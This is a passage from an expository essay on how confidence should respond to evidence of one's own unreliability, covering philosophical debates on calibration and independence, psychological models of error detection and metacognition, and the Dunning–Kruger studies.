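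In the other test you fill in a blank. You read the same question and write "15". Then you learn that you have taken a drug that makes people get this sort of question wrong four times out of five, although they feel clear-headed, and that you have done just as badly on it before. Christensen thinks your confidence in your answer should fall to about 20%. In both tests the question entails the answer 15 and the statistic is 20%. But the arithmetic outweighs a statistic about where examiners put right answers, not one about how well you do arithmetic.

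### The independence principle

In *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, Schoenfield (2015) imagines a cocky pilot who accepts that pilots at her altitude get their calculations right only half the time. Before calculating whether she has enough fuel, she would have given herself a 50% chance of getting the answer right. Once she concludes that she has enough, she reasons that since she does have enough fuel, her conclusion is correct, and this must be one of the times when she got it right.

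Like Roxanne, she is checking a result against a belief she copied from it. Christensen and others propose to rule this out with an independence principle, under which you mustn't rely on a piece of reasoning being correct when you assess its reliability.

Critics have looked for cases in which people seem entitled to break this rule. Suppose you and a friend you considered as reliable as yourself each add up the same short list of numbers. You get 17 and check it several times with a pencil and a calculator. Your friend, who has apparently been just as careful, says the answer is 13. You should stay confident in 17 and wonder what has happened to her. You might explain your confidence by saying, "She got 13, but it's 17," which sounds like relying on your own sum.

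Christensen answers that you can rely on facts about your reasoning without relying on the reasoning itself. Two people who are sober, sincere and careful will almost never disagree about a simple sum they have both checked repeatedly. So if you and someone else do disagree, one of you is probably confused, careless or joking. You know that you are none of these, but you can't be equally sure about the other person. You could have worked this out before you saw the numbers, and the example is in fact convincing without them.

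Michael Arsenault and Zachary Irving offered a harder case, which Christensen calls Tricky Question. You are taking a multiple-choice test in which some questions have a "decoy", a wrong answer that looks right at first. On a question about dice you are drawn to C, then realise that C counts the 2 twice, and choose A. Your friend, who usually does as well as you, chooses C. You would naturally think she fell for the decoy by counting the 2 twice, and Arsenault and Irving see nothing wrong with dismissing her answer for that reason. They add that if you wanted to be sure, you would recheck the mathematics rather than check whether C had really looked like a decoy to you.

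Again there is a fact about your reasoning that would do instead. You seem to have spotted a decoy and your friend has chosen it, and in that situation you are usually right. Christensen thinks that going over the mathematics helps for a similar reason, because reasoning that gives the same result twice is more likely to be sound. (How much more likely depends on whether you would make the same slip again.)

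To find out which reason justifies dismissing your friend's answer, he changes the facts of the case but keeps the mathematics the same. In Extra-Tricky Question, half of the trick questions have double decoys, which are right answers that look like decoys. In past disagreements of this kind, your friend has been right as often as you. You go through the same steps, reject C because it counts the 2 twice, and hear that she has chosen C. This time you can't dismiss her answer. But if "she counted the 2 twice" were a good enough reason in the original case, it should be good enough in this case too, because you have the same grounds for it. The difference is that here you don't have a record of usually being right in such disagreements.

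This is a strong reply because it doesn't depend on which justification feels more natural. It also explains why the other justification feels legitimate. Once you have dismissed your friend's answer on independent grounds, you are free to use your own reasoning to explain where she went wrong.

Thomas Kelly objects to the independence principle with the example of someone who denies the Holocaust. You believe it happened because of a large body of historical evidence, most of which the denier doesn't know. His denial shouldn't make you any less confident. Kelly thinks you can reason that this evidence strongly supports your belief, that the denier is ignorant of it, and that his opinion is therefore untrustworthy. That argument relies on your own assessment of what the evidence supports, which the independence principle forbids.

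Christensen replies that Kelly doesn't describe the evidence, and that any realistic description seems to provide independent grounds. If you learned about the Holocaust from museums, university courses or historians, you know that these are generally good sources on such matters, and that the denier has consulted nothing comparable. You can know this without assuming that your conclusion is right.

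In his next variation, you and your colleague Wendy forecast the weather from the same data. You have equally good records, and each of you has been right in half of your past disagreements. You predict rain and she doesn't. You can't dismiss her forecast on the grounds that the data support rain, even if they do. Yet Kelly allows the same kind of argument against the denier.

Kelly gives another reason why you can't dismiss Wendy. He says you should believe what your total evidence supports, and after you hear her forecast, it no longer supports rain. Christensen agrees, but asks why the evidence stops supporting rain. The question is most pressing in mathematics, where your evidence may entail your answer whatever other people think. Kelly accepts that this is a puzzle, but he doubts that solving it requires an independence principle.

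### What exactly must you set aside?

Christensen admits that nobody has yet stated the principle precisely. Suppose you and a friend work out your shares of a restaurant bill and disagree. You can't simply set aside the bill, because if it has three 7s on it and your friend is bad at sums involving 7s, you should take that into account. Setting aside only the calculation you have already done isn't enough either, because a pilot who sees her altitude before she starts to calculate has reason to distrust any calculation she might do.

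In Christensen's *Formulating Independence*, a doctor called Freny uses one blood test to rule out two diseases. The first is easy to rule out, but ruling out the second takes complicated statistics. She then learns that she has taken a drug that impairs only complicated statistical reasoning. She should still be confident that her patient doesn't have the first disease, but she can no longer be confident about the second.

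Christensen proposes that you treat yourself like a measuring device. You set aside everything that bears directly on the question, and ask how likely the conclusion is given that someone in your condition reached it in the way you did. Freny reached one conclusion by simple reasoning, which the drug doesn't affect, so she can trust it. In another of his examples, Alicia is 99% sure of the answer to a logic puzzle, then learns that she has taken a drug that makes such confident answers wrong 30% of the time. Her confidence should fall to about 70%.

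This is harder to apply to a large dispute, such as one between economists about minimum wages, because much of what each of them knows bears on the question. If they set all of it aside, they may have little left to judge anyone's reliability by, including their own. Christensen suggests that people are entitled by default to some trust in their own thinking, and need strong independent evidence before they give it up. This resembles Crispin Wright's view that we are entitled by default to trust our faculties, and a sceptic could raise the same objection to it.

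Schoenfield (2022), in *Deferring to Doubt*, is more pessimistic. She argues that no one can justify a principle that requires people to give up beliefs in cases like Aisha's without also justifying scepticism about everything. Christensen doesn't claim to have solved the problem, and he leaves open what to do about evidence that you are bad at judging evidence about your own reliability.

### By how much should confidence fall?

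An example adapted from Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz shows where the main answers differ. Two pilots, Anton and Ana, have identical planes and readings. The readings, interpreted correctly, establish that both have enough fuel. Anton calculates correctly and is 99% confident that he has enough, while Ana makes a mistake and is 99% confident that she doesn't. Both then learn that pilots at their altitude get this calculation right only 60% of the time.

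Calibrationists hold that your confidence should match your expected reliability, assessed independently of the reasoning in question. Under one version of this rule, which Roger White stated but didn't endorse, your confidence in a conclusion you draw from evidence should equal the reliability you would have expected of yourself beforehand. Anton should then be 60% confident that he has enough fuel. Ana should be 60% confident that she doesn't have enough, and so 40% confident that she does.

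The same idea applies when you disagree with a peer, which is what philosophers call someone who has the same evidence as you and is equally good at assessing it. If a peer disagrees with you on a yes-or-no question, one of you is wrong, and beforehand you would have thought each of you was equally likely to be wrong. This implies that you should be 50% confident in your answer. Adam Elga defended a version of this called the equal weight view.

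Schoenfield's main objection in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* is that matching your confidence to your reliability in this way makes rationality too easy to achieve. On this view, Ana is exactly as rational as Anton, even though she misread her evidence. Anyone who expects to be reliable and is correspondingly confident would count as rational, however badly she reasoned. Schoenfield allows there may be exceptions, but thinks they are far too few.

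Sliwa and Horowitz avoid this by applying the 60% to whatever the evidence really supports. Anton should still be 60% confident that he has enough fuel, but so should Ana. She can't follow this advice. She thinks her readings show that she is short of fuel, and nothing she has learned about hypoxia tells her that she is one of the pilots who got it wrong. (Ye defends a different version of calibrationism, which discounts the original evidence.)

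Both versions, as I stated them for Anton and Ana, leave out what the pilots knew before they calculated. Suppose 80 of every 100 flights like theirs have enough fuel, and pilots make mistakes equally often whether or not they have enough.

| | Pilot concludes "enough" | Pilot concludes "not enough" |
|---|---|---|
| 80 flights with enough fuel | 48 | 32 |
| 20 flights without enough fuel | 8 | 12 |

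Of the 56 pilots who conclude that they have enough fuel, 48 are right, so Anton should be about 86% confident that he has enough. Of the 44 who conclude that they don't, 32 actually do, so Ana should be about 73% confident that she has enough, even though she concluded that she doesn't.

Schoenfield (2025), in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, shows that evidence of chance-level reasoning should return you to the confidence you had before you reasoned, rather than always to 50%, as is commonly thought. If hypoxic pilots were right only half the time, both Anton and Ana should return to 80%.

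Sherrilyn Roush's recalibration rule uses a calibration curve, which shows how often a statement turns out to be true when a person has a given confidence in it. If you find that your confidence in $q$ is $x$, and the objective probability of $q$ when you have that confidence is $y$, you should change your confidence to $y$. Roush derives this from the Principal Principle, David Lewis's rule that your confidence in something should match what you take its objective chance to be. In the example, pilots who are 99% confident that they have enough fuel have enough 86% of the time, and pilots who are 1% confident have enough 73% of the time, so the rule gives these figures directly as the corrected confidence.

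Ana can follow this rule because she only has to know how confident she is, not whether she calculated correctly. The rule can also raise the confidence of people who have been underconfident in the past. But someone has to build the curve from the outcomes of flights like Ana's.

One way to compare the rules is by Brier score, where lower is better. The last column shows the average score each rule would get if the pilots on all 100 flights followed it.

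| Rule | Anton's confidence that he has enough | Ana's confidence that she has enough | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the warning | 99% | 1% | 0.392 |
| Give 60% to your own conclusion | 60% | 40% | 0.240 |
| Give 60% to what the readings support | 60% | 60% | 0.160 |
| Ignore the calculation | 80% | 80% | 0.160 |
| Recalibrate from the record | 86% | 73% | 0.156 |
| Give 99% to what the readings support | 99% | 99% | 0.0001 |

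Recalibrating scores barely better than ignoring the calculation, because a calculation that is right 60% of the time adds little to a good prior estimate. Believing what the readings support scores best by far, but only pilots who can still interpret the readings correctly could do that.

### Does correct reasoning keep its force?

Some philosophers nevertheless think that Anton should stay at 99%. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that the view that he should become less confident is very hard to fit into a general theory of rationality. Suppose there is a rule that you should believe what your evidence entails, with an exception for people who have reason to think they are impaired. People may also have reason to doubt that they are applying the exception correctly, so it needs an exception of its own, and so on. The series could stop at a rule that no such doubt can defeat, but Lasonen-Aarnio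 asks why the original rule couldn't then have been like that.

On her view, Anton should remain confident that he has enough fuel while also believing that his evidence may well not support this. Horowitz objects that he would then have to attribute his true belief to luck. He could also count a series of such beliefs as an excellent track record, as Roxanne did with her gauge, and conclude that hypoxia had never affected him.

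Michael Titelbaum also thinks that correct reasoning keeps its force, but he rejects this combination of beliefs. He holds that a rational person can't be mistaken about what rationality requires in her situation. In his phrase, "mistakes about rationality are mistakes of rationality". Views of this kind imply that Anton should dismiss the warning. The usual objection is that this is dogmatic, and that Anton would be reckless to set off across the Pacific with a plane full of passengers.

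Several philosophers try to explain why both sides seem to have a point. In earlier work, Schoenfield distinguishes the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. If you have to leave home at 10:30 but always run late, the best plan to follow is to leave at 10:30, but the best plan to make is to leave at 10. Similarly, pilots who succeeded in believing what their readings support would score 0.0001. Hypoxic pilots who planned to do so would each trust their own calculation and score 0.392, so recalibrating is a much better plan to make.

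Smithies instead thinks that a pilot like Anton has good evidence that he has enough fuel, but that an imperfect reasoner can't properly base his belief on that evidence once he has reason to think he is hypoxic. Lasonen-Aarnio has more recently suggested that a pilot who ignores the warning responds correctly to his evidence, but shows a disposition that will often lead him to make mistakes. All these accounts allow that something is wrong with ignoring the warning, and Anton can't tell from the cockpit whether he is in his own position or Ana's.

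### Is the doubt about what is rational?

Many philosophers assume that Anton's doubt is about what his evidence makes it rational to believe. He becomes less sure that the readings support the answer "enough", and so less sure that he has enough. On a simple version of this view, your confidence should equal the average of the levels that might be rational, weighted by how likely you think each one is.

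Timothy Williamson's example of an unmarked clock raises a problem for that rule. Chloe glances at a clock with a minute hand but no markings. The hand is at 20 minutes past, but she can't be certain it isn't at 19 or 21. Suppose it's rational for her to give 50% confidence to the true position and 25% to the position on each side. If the hand were at 19 or 21, the rational confidence in 20 would be only 25%. Since she thinks there is a 50% chance that it's at one of those, the average of the levels that might be rational is 37.5%, and following the rule would mean abandoning the 50% that we supposed was rational. Some philosophers conclude that she should be guided by how reliable she is instead.

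Schoenfield's 2025 paper makes a more general argument. She considers a pilot who is 50% confident that she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. The pilot then receives readings that strongly support either having enough fuel or not having enough. She concludes that she has enough, then learns that hypoxia has made her reasoning no more reliable than chance. Most people who think she should respond to the warning think her confidence should return to 50%.

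We might treat her reasoning as an instrument that indicates what the readings support. When you learn that an instrument is no better than chance, you should return to the confidence you had before you used it. So the warning should leave her 50% confident that the readings support "enough" only if she was 50% confident of that before she started to reason.

But defenders of this account also say that her confidence about the fuel should follow her opinion about what is rational. If she thinks the readings are equally likely to support 99% or 1% confidence that she has enough fuel, she should be 50% confident when she receives them. That contradicts the description of the case, in which the readings alone make it rational to be confident that she has enough.

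The account still fails if the readings support neither answer by themselves, and support "enough" only in combination with the fact that the pilot has reached that conclusion. A pilot who understood this would be almost certain that the readings by themselves don't support "enough". She then couldn't sincerely conclude that they do, so the instrument would have no output. Schoenfield traces the problem to using one notion of rationality both as what the instrument measures and as the standard for using it.

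Giving up the comparison with instruments creates its own problem. Before take-off, the pilot doesn't think her blood oxygen will make any difference to what the readings show about the fuel. By the usual Bayesian rule, she should therefore plan to ignore any hypoxia warning. This is the plan with the score of 0.0001, and it assumes that she will interpret the readings correctly.

Schoenfield suggests that the pilot's doubt isn't about rationality, because she never needs a view about what the readings make it rational to believe. Schoenfield distinguishes the opinions you would give at once from the opinions you would reach after thinking. Before the pilot does the calculation, she would be undecided if asked at once, but she treats the opinion she would reach by thinking as an expert's. Once she has thought, she adopts it. When she hears that she is hypoxic, she stops treating it as an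 expert's and becomes undecided again.

Schoenfield offers this as a description of what she does when she gives up a belief for such reasons, not as a theory of ideal rationality. Her immediate opinions change as Bayesians say they should, but the opinions she would reach by thinking don't. Before the flight, careful thought would have made her confident about the fuel given those readings, even supposing she was hypoxic. Once she is in the air and has heard the warning, no amount of thinking will make her confident.

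## How can one brain notice its own mistake?

Anton and Ana can't tell from the cockpit which of them has miscalculated. In other situations, people notice their own mistakes almost immediately. A typist often knows she has hit the wrong key before she looks at the screen. This is puzzling. If she had the information to know the key was wrong, why did she press it?

### How quickly do people notice?

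Starting in the 1960s, the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt found that people making simple choices under time pressure could reliably detect and correct their errors without feedback. According to Yeung and Summerfield, some corrections came within 10 to 20 milliseconds of the error, far too soon for someone to have felt the wrong movement and reacted to it. People sometimes made these corrections even when told not to.

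Rabbitt compared the process to a committee that acts before all its members have voted, so the later votes may show that it acted wrongly. In support of this, people were worse at correcting errors when the stimulus appeared only briefly, which left them less information to process after responding.

In an experiment by Resulaj and colleagues, people watched a cloud of moving dots and pushed a handle towards a target on the left or right to show which way the dots were going. The dots vanished as soon as the handle moved. People still sometimes set off towards one target and then veered towards the other, and they switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. Since the dots were gone by then, their brains were apparently still processing the last ones they had seen.

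Errors also show up in brain recordings. Many studies use a task in which people identify the middle letter of a string such as SHS and ignore the others. The voltage over the front and centre of the scalp dips within a tenth of a second of a wrong response. Researchers call this dip the error-related negativity and trace it to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. A positive wave, the error positivity, follows a few tenths of a second later. LoTemplio, Lopes and colleagues (2023) note in *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior* that researchers still know little about how the early dip affects what people do next.

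The two signals seem to reflect different processes. In one task, people had to look away from a target. They corrected every mistaken glance towards it but noticed only half of these mistakes. The early dip was equally large whether or not they noticed the mistake, while the later wave appeared clearly only when they did.

In *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) used a task in which people could know they were wrong without knowing the right answer. Participants had to press whichever of three keys matched the middle letter, and the surrounding letters always matched a different key. On a third of the trials, a meaningless pattern replaced the middle letter, so nobody could know the right key, but pressing the key for the surrounding letters was still a mistake. The 21 of 33 participants included in the main analysis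 caught 82% of these mistakes, and their recordings showed the later wave but no clear early dip. When the middle letter was visible, they caught 85% of their errors and wrongly reported an error after only 0.5% of correct responses.

This analysis leaves out 12 people who caught fewer than 40% of their mistakes when there was no middle letter. A small early dip also appears if the errors are compared with a different set of correct responses. Still, the results suggest that people have more than one way of noticing a mistake. These participants could work out that they had made one from what they had just done and a rule they knew.

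In most of these experiments, people made mistakes because they were hurrying. Yeung and Summerfield point out that when a visual judgement is difficult even with plenty of time, people are often unsure of their answer but rarely certain that it is wrong. A doctor who clicks on the wrong drug in a menu may notice at once, but late votes are unlikely to help one who never learned to read the scan in front of her. (A similar idea, that people with little skill lack the knowledge to see their mistakes, is one explanation of the disputed Dunning–Kruger effect.)

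### Three models of confidence

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, compare three models of how people arrive at their confidence. Take the moving dots again, and write $d=+1$ if they are moving right and $d=-1$ if they are moving left. The viewer's brain receives a sample of evidence, $X_{act}$, which is centred on $d$ but includes random noise. She chooses "right" if the sample is above zero and "left" otherwise. Her confidence $z$ is the probability that her choice $a$ matches the true direction, given the evidence $X_{conf}$ that she has when she judges it:

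$$z=P(a=d\mid X_{conf},a).$$

The models differ in where $X_{conf}$ comes from. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1, and left and right are equally likely. The viewer then chooses correctly 84% of the time. This time the dots are moving left, but her sample is +0.4, so she chooses "right".

The first-order model assumes that she judges her choice by the same sample she used to make it, so $X_{conf}=X_{act}$. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the dots are moving right is

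$$P(d=1\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2x/\sigma^2}},$$

which is 69% when $x=0.4$. A sample closer to zero would make her less confident, so her confidence can warn her that a choice is shaky. But in a choice between two options it can never fall below 50%. If her sample had favoured "left" even slightly, she would have chosen "left". Someone who worked like this could be unsure of a choice but could never conclude that it was probably wrong.

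The post-decisional model adds evidence that arrives after the choice:

$$X_{conf}=X_{act}+X_{new}.$$

If the new sample is −1.0, the total is −0.6. The formula above also works for the sum of two samples with independent noise of the same size, and here it gives 23%. She now thinks the dots were probably moving left and that she made a mistake. This is essentially Rabbitt's committee, and it answers the question about the typist, who pressed the key before all the evidence was in.

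Both models assume that she still has the evidence behind her choice when she judges it. She may have partly forgotten it, or the parts of the brain that produce her confidence may receive only a noisy version of it. In the second-order model, she judges the choice using a distinct but correlated signal. The two signals have a joint normal distribution:

$$\begin{pmatrix}X_{act}\\X_{conf}\end{pmatrix}\sim N\left(\begin{pmatrix}d\\d\end{pmatrix},\begin{pmatrix}\sigma_{act}^2&\rho\,\sigma_{act}\sigma_{conf}\\\rho\,\sigma_{act}\sigma_{conf}&\sigma_{conf}^2\end{pmatrix}\right).$$

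Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the noise in the two signals, which is a precise version of error correlation. When she judges her choice, she knows what she chose but not the value of $X_{act}$ that led her to choose it. She is in the same position as a colleague who watched the same dots, heard her say "right", and now has to estimate the chance that she was correct. The calculation is also the same:

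$$P(d\mid X_{conf},a)\propto P(d\mid X_{conf})\,P(a\mid X_{conf},d).$$

The first factor is what the second signal indicates about the dots. The other factor is how likely she was to make this choice if the dots were moving in a given direction.

Suppose that the two signals are equally noisy, their noise is uncorrelated, and the second signal is −1.0. This signal alone gives odds of 0.135 that the dots are moving right, a probability of about 12%. But she chose "right", and because her choices are correct 84% of the time, she is 5.3 times as likely to choose "right" when the dots are moving right as when they are moving left. Multiplying the odds by 5.3 gives 0.72, a probability of 42%. She suspects a mistake, but less strongly than in the post-decisional model, where she still had the first sample and knew it was only +0.4.

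Her own choice is therefore evidence about the dots. If the second signal is exactly zero and the noise is uncorrelated, she should be 84% confident, because she knows she is usually right. If the correlation is 0.6, she should be only 69% confident, since a second signal of zero suggests the first was weak too. If the signals are perfectly correlated and equally noisy, they are identical, and her confidence is 50%, as in the first-order model.

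All these figures assume that she knows how noisy her signals are. If she thought the standard deviation was 0.7 when it was really 1, the first-order model would give her 84% confidence at +0.4 instead of the correct 69%. Fleming and Daw show that mistaken beliefs like this, including mistakes about the correlation, can produce many patterns of over- and underconfidence.

### What is a second look worth?

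Signal detection theory is the mathematical study of how well an observer can tell signals apart in noise. It measures sensitivity by $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the centres of the two evidence distributions divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Under the same assumptions, the centres for a single look at the dots are at −1 and +1 and the standard deviation is 1, so $d'$ is 2.

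Now suppose that the viewer takes a second look of equal quality and remembers the first. The best she can do is average the two samples. The average is still centred on −1 or +1, and its variance is

$$\frac{1+1+2\rho}{4}=\frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

Dividing the distance between the centres by the square root of this variance gives

$$d'_{both}=d'_{one}\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}.$$

The second look raises her sensitivity by 41% if the noise in the two looks is uncorrelated, by about 5% if the correlation is 0.8, and not at all if the correlation is 1.

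| Correlation of noise | Chance the second look is wrong if the first was | Gain in sensitivity from using both | Accuracy using both | Errors noticed in the second-order model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 41% | 92% | 57% |
| 0.6 | 46% | 12% | 87% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 62% | 5% | 85% | 19% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 84% | 0% |

The last column shows how often her confidence in a wrong choice would fall below 50% if she based it only on the second signal and the choice she made. In the first three rows, she would also suspect a mistake after 2% or 3% of her correct choices.

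If every pair of looks has the same correlation $\rho$, the noise they share never averages out, so sensitivity can never rise above $1/\sqrt{\rho}$ times its original value, however many times she looks. At a correlation of 0.8, the gain can't exceed 12%. One better look, perhaps after a night's sleep, could improve her sensitivity by more than that.

Memory may often work like this. *Sometimes memory misleads* examines the idea that some items produce systematically misleading memory signals that stay roughly constant from one test to the next. If so, people who quickly but wrongly recognise an item should tend to be confidently wrong when asked about it again. The study presents its results as stronger evidence for such signals.

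### Can confidence be better informed than the choice?

To measure how well people judge their own choices, researchers have to separate that ability from how good the choices are. The AUC, as a measure of discrimination, doesn't separate the two. Suppose our viewer bases her confidence on exactly the evidence behind her choices. When her $d'$ is 2, the AUC of her confidence is 0.80. If the dots become harder to see and her $d'$ falls to 1, her accuracy falls to 69% and the AUC to 0.66. She still uses all the evidence behind her choices, but she has less of it.

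Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a measure called meta-$d'$ to deal with this. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) defines it as the $d'$ we would expect from the confidence ratings alone, if an ideal observer had produced them. Dividing it by the actual $d'$ gives metacognitive efficiency, also known as the M-ratio:

$$M=\frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}.$$

Our viewer has an M-ratio of 1 in both conditions. If her $d'$ were 2 but her ratings separated right from wrong choices only as well as those of an ideal observer with a $d'$ of 1.5, her M-ratio would be 0.75. Researchers usually interpret the ratio as the share of the information behind people's decisions that they also use in their confidence ratings.

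A ratio below 1 can arise if noise enters the confidence signal after the choice. In blindsight, an extreme case, people with damage to the visual cortex can respond to objects far better than chance but have little idea whether their responses are right. Fleming and Daw also describe patients with damage at the front of the prefrontal cortex who performed normally on a visual task but whose confidence matched their accuracy less closely.

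A ratio above 1 is impossible if confidence comes only from the evidence behind the choice, and Maniscalco and Lau suggested that such results might be estimation errors. But Fleming and Daw say they routinely see ratios above 1 in experiments. In their simulations, the ratio was often above 1 when the confidence signal was less noisy than the decision signal and the two were only partly correlated. The simulated observers with high ratios also detected more of their own errors. Confidence can be better informed than the choice because some information arrives too late for the choice or reaches only the process that produces confidence.

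This interpretation depends on measuring the ratio properly. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on six large datasets. Meta-$d'$ rose steeply when the task became easier, while the M-ratio tended to fall slightly. M-ratios calculated separately from each person's odd and even trials agreed closely, but those from different days agreed much less well, with a reliability of only 0.42 even when each came from 400 trials. Researchers will therefore need a lot of data to tell whether one person has better insight than another.

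The M-ratio also assumes a particular model of how people produce confidence ratings. In *A Comprehensive Comparison of Static Models of Perceptual Confidence*, Rausch compared that model with ten others across 13 experiments. At least one alternative fitted better in every experiment, and Rausch concludes that the field's widespread reliance on the ratio is "misplaced". Simulations by Rausch and Hellman suggest that apparent differences in insight, as measured by the ratio, may come from differences in task performance or in where people set their thresholds for a choice or a confidence rating.

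The usual method also requires a choice between two alternatives. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) explains that if researchers apply it to language models that write free-form answers, the ratio is close to 1 no matter how well the models judge those answers.

### Which model fits the evidence?

Some findings that seem to show a separate error detector are compatible with all three models. For example, when the evidence is stronger, people tend to be more confident in their correct choices and less confident in their wrong ones. Fleming and Daw show that the first-order model predicts this too. If the dots are moving strongly to the left, the samples are centred far below zero. A sample that leads to a mistaken "right" will usually be only just above zero, so the viewer won't be very confident.

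Error detection is more informative. If people conclude that a choice they have just made is probably wrong, the first-order model can't fully explain their confidence. But they could have reached that conclusion from evidence received after choosing or from a second signal, and error detection alone doesn't show which.

Recordings from monkeys seemed to support a first-order account. Kiani and colleagues had monkeys judge the direction of moving dots and sometimes offered them a smaller but certain reward instead. They tended to take the certain reward when the motion was weak. On those trials, the neurons that normally build up activity for one choice or the other stayed at an intermediate level. The researchers concluded that these neurons could account for the monkeys' confidence without a separate monitoring process. Yeung and Summerfield reply that activity after the dots vanished also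 helped predict when the monkeys would take the certain reward, so later processing may also have contributed to their confidence.

Other work suggests at least some separation between making a choice and judging it. When researchers temporarily inactivated part of the pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain, monkeys turned down more of the difficult choices but were no worse at the ones they made. Fleming and colleagues think that such findings require some separate representation, but they caution that it needn't represent the choice itself, because a person can use information about the stimulus to judge how likely she is to be right.

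Only the second-order model predicts that making a choice will itself improve people's confidence judgements. In an anagram experiment that Fleming and Daw discuss, people were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones when they rated their confidence after answering instead of before. Wokke, Achoui and Cleeremans (2020), in *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making*, found a similar effect when people judged whether a set of moving dots was mostly red or mostly green. They added a one-second pause to every condition so that people who answered first wouldn't have longer to think. The behavioural analysis included only 15 participants in one experiment and 19 in the other. The effect was weak in each, but the combined evidence was stronger.

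The effect may not be general. In *Do confidence computations rely on post-decisional evidence?*, Korchani and Guggenmos report that a 2025 study by Matthews and colleagues varied the order of decisions and found no overall effect on the M-ratio. This result doesn't rule out the second-order model, because the model predicts little benefit from acting when the two signals are strongly correlated.

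The time people take to rate their confidence hasn't settled the matter either. In several studies, researchers found that people give high ratings faster, and took this as a sign that people keep gathering evidence after they choose. *Confidence response times* challenges that interpretation. Herregods, Vermeylen and Desender (2024), in *Flexible Relations Between Confidence and Confidence RTs in Post-Decisional Models of Confidence*, defend post-decisional models by arguing that they allow various relationships between confidence and speed. This flexibility protects the models from the challenge but makes response times a weaker test of them. Herregods and colleagues acknowledge that there is no strong evidence that people work out their confidence only after choosing.

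People may not use the same method for every task. In Rausch's comparison, a model based on the decision process alone fitted best when people judged which display had more dots. When people compared line lengths, the best-fitting model used evidence gathered in parallel with the decision. For several other visual tasks, the best-fitting models added information about how reliable the evidence was.

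Researchers also disagree about how error correlation affects self-knowledge. In Fleming and Daw's model, a stronger correlation between the two signals makes people worse at recognising their mistakes. The stochastic detection and retrieval model, a rival model of memory, also has two correlated signals but predicts the opposite. In that model, people rate their confidence by comparing the second signal with fixed thresholds, without working out how likely their choice was to be right. The more closely the second signal resembles the one behind the choice, the more closely their confidence follows their performance. Fleming and Daw suggest testing the two predictions against each other.

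## How accurate is human self-assessment, and does checking again help?

If people judged their answers using only the knowledge that produced them, those who lacked the knowledge would make mistakes and fail to notice them. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, called this a "dual burden". They gave the example of grammar, where you need to know the same rule to notice an ungrammatical sentence as to avoid writing one. Their account closely resembles the first-order model of confidence, applied to skill.

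"Unskilled and Unaware of It" (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) argues that people who lack a skill often overestimate their ability, but not in every area. Basketball coaches can recognize good play and still know that they can't dunk. Hardly anyone overestimates their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs, because most people have no idea where to start.

### The quartile studies

Kruger and Dunning gave Cornell students tests of reasoning and grammar and asked them to estimate their percentile rank among their classmates. They then sorted the students into quarters by actual score.

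| Test | Lowest quarter: actual percentile | Lowest quarter: guess | Highest quarter: actual percentile | Highest quarter: guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning (45 students) | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| Grammar (84 students) | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
| Card puzzles (140 students) | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |

The weakest students thought they had done slightly better than average. This pattern became known as the Dunning–Kruger effect.

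Some weeks after the grammar test, the students in the top and bottom quarters came back to grade five classmates' papers. The grades that the top students gave had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom students. After seeing the papers, the top students raised their estimates of their own rank, which made the estimates more accurate. The bottom students didn't lower theirs, even though they had seen better work than their own.

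The card puzzles gave a more direct test. In one, four cards show A, 7, B and 4, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. To test the rule, you have to turn over A and 4, but many people choose A and 7. Students in the lowest quarter solved an average of 0.3 puzzles out of ten and thought they had solved 5.5. Half the students then had a ten-minute lesson in this kind of reasoning. When the students went back over their own tests, low scorers who had taken the lesson correctly identified 9.3 of their ten answers as right or wrong, compared with 3.5 for those who hadn't. The low scorers who had taken the lesson also lowered their estimate of how many puzzles they had solved from 5.3 to 1.0.

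Someone who gets almost every puzzle wrong is probably following a wrong rule, and will approve the same answers when she checks them by it. The lesson shows that people can find their old mistakes once somebody teaches them the right rule, but not that poor self-insight produced the pattern in the table.

### Could noise produce the same pattern?

When two measures are imperfectly correlated, people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. This effect, called regression to the mean, would make weak students overestimate their rank and strong students underestimate theirs even if they all had equally good insight. Kruger and Dunning accepted that it played some part but argued that it couldn't be the whole explanation. It should make both groups equally wrong, they said, but the lowest quarter was nearly four times as far off as the highest.

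Burson and colleagues answered this with a "noise-plus-bias" account, in which people are unsure of their rank and guess something close to an optimistic default. Suppose that someone at percentile $r$ guesses, on average,

$$65+0.3\,(r-50).$$

People in the lowest quarter have an average percentile of 12.5 but guess 54, 41 points too high. Those in the highest quarter have an average of 87.5 but guess 76, 11 points too low. These figures are close to those for the card puzzles, even though the formula assumes everyone has the same insight. If the default were 50 instead of 65, both groups would be wrong by 26 points. The optimistic default therefore adds 15 points to the lowest quarter's error and subtracts 15 from the highest quarter's.

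Luck on the test adds to the effect. A bad day may put a student in the lowest quarter, and the same low score makes her guess look too high. Researchers can remove this problem by measuring skill on one set of questions and self-assessment on another, but people's guesses about themselves will still be noisy.

Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, attribute the effect to the limits of the grading scale. For example, a student who usually scores 97 out of 100 has much more room to guess too low than too high. Magnus and Peresetsky asked 665 economics students in Moscow to predict their exam grades, and concluded that these limits alone explain the effect. Their data make this doubtful, because they had to assume random errors of about 30 points to match the observed curve closely, while the gap between predictions and grades had a standard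 deviation of only about 13. The average grade was also 40, so most students were far from either end of the scale.

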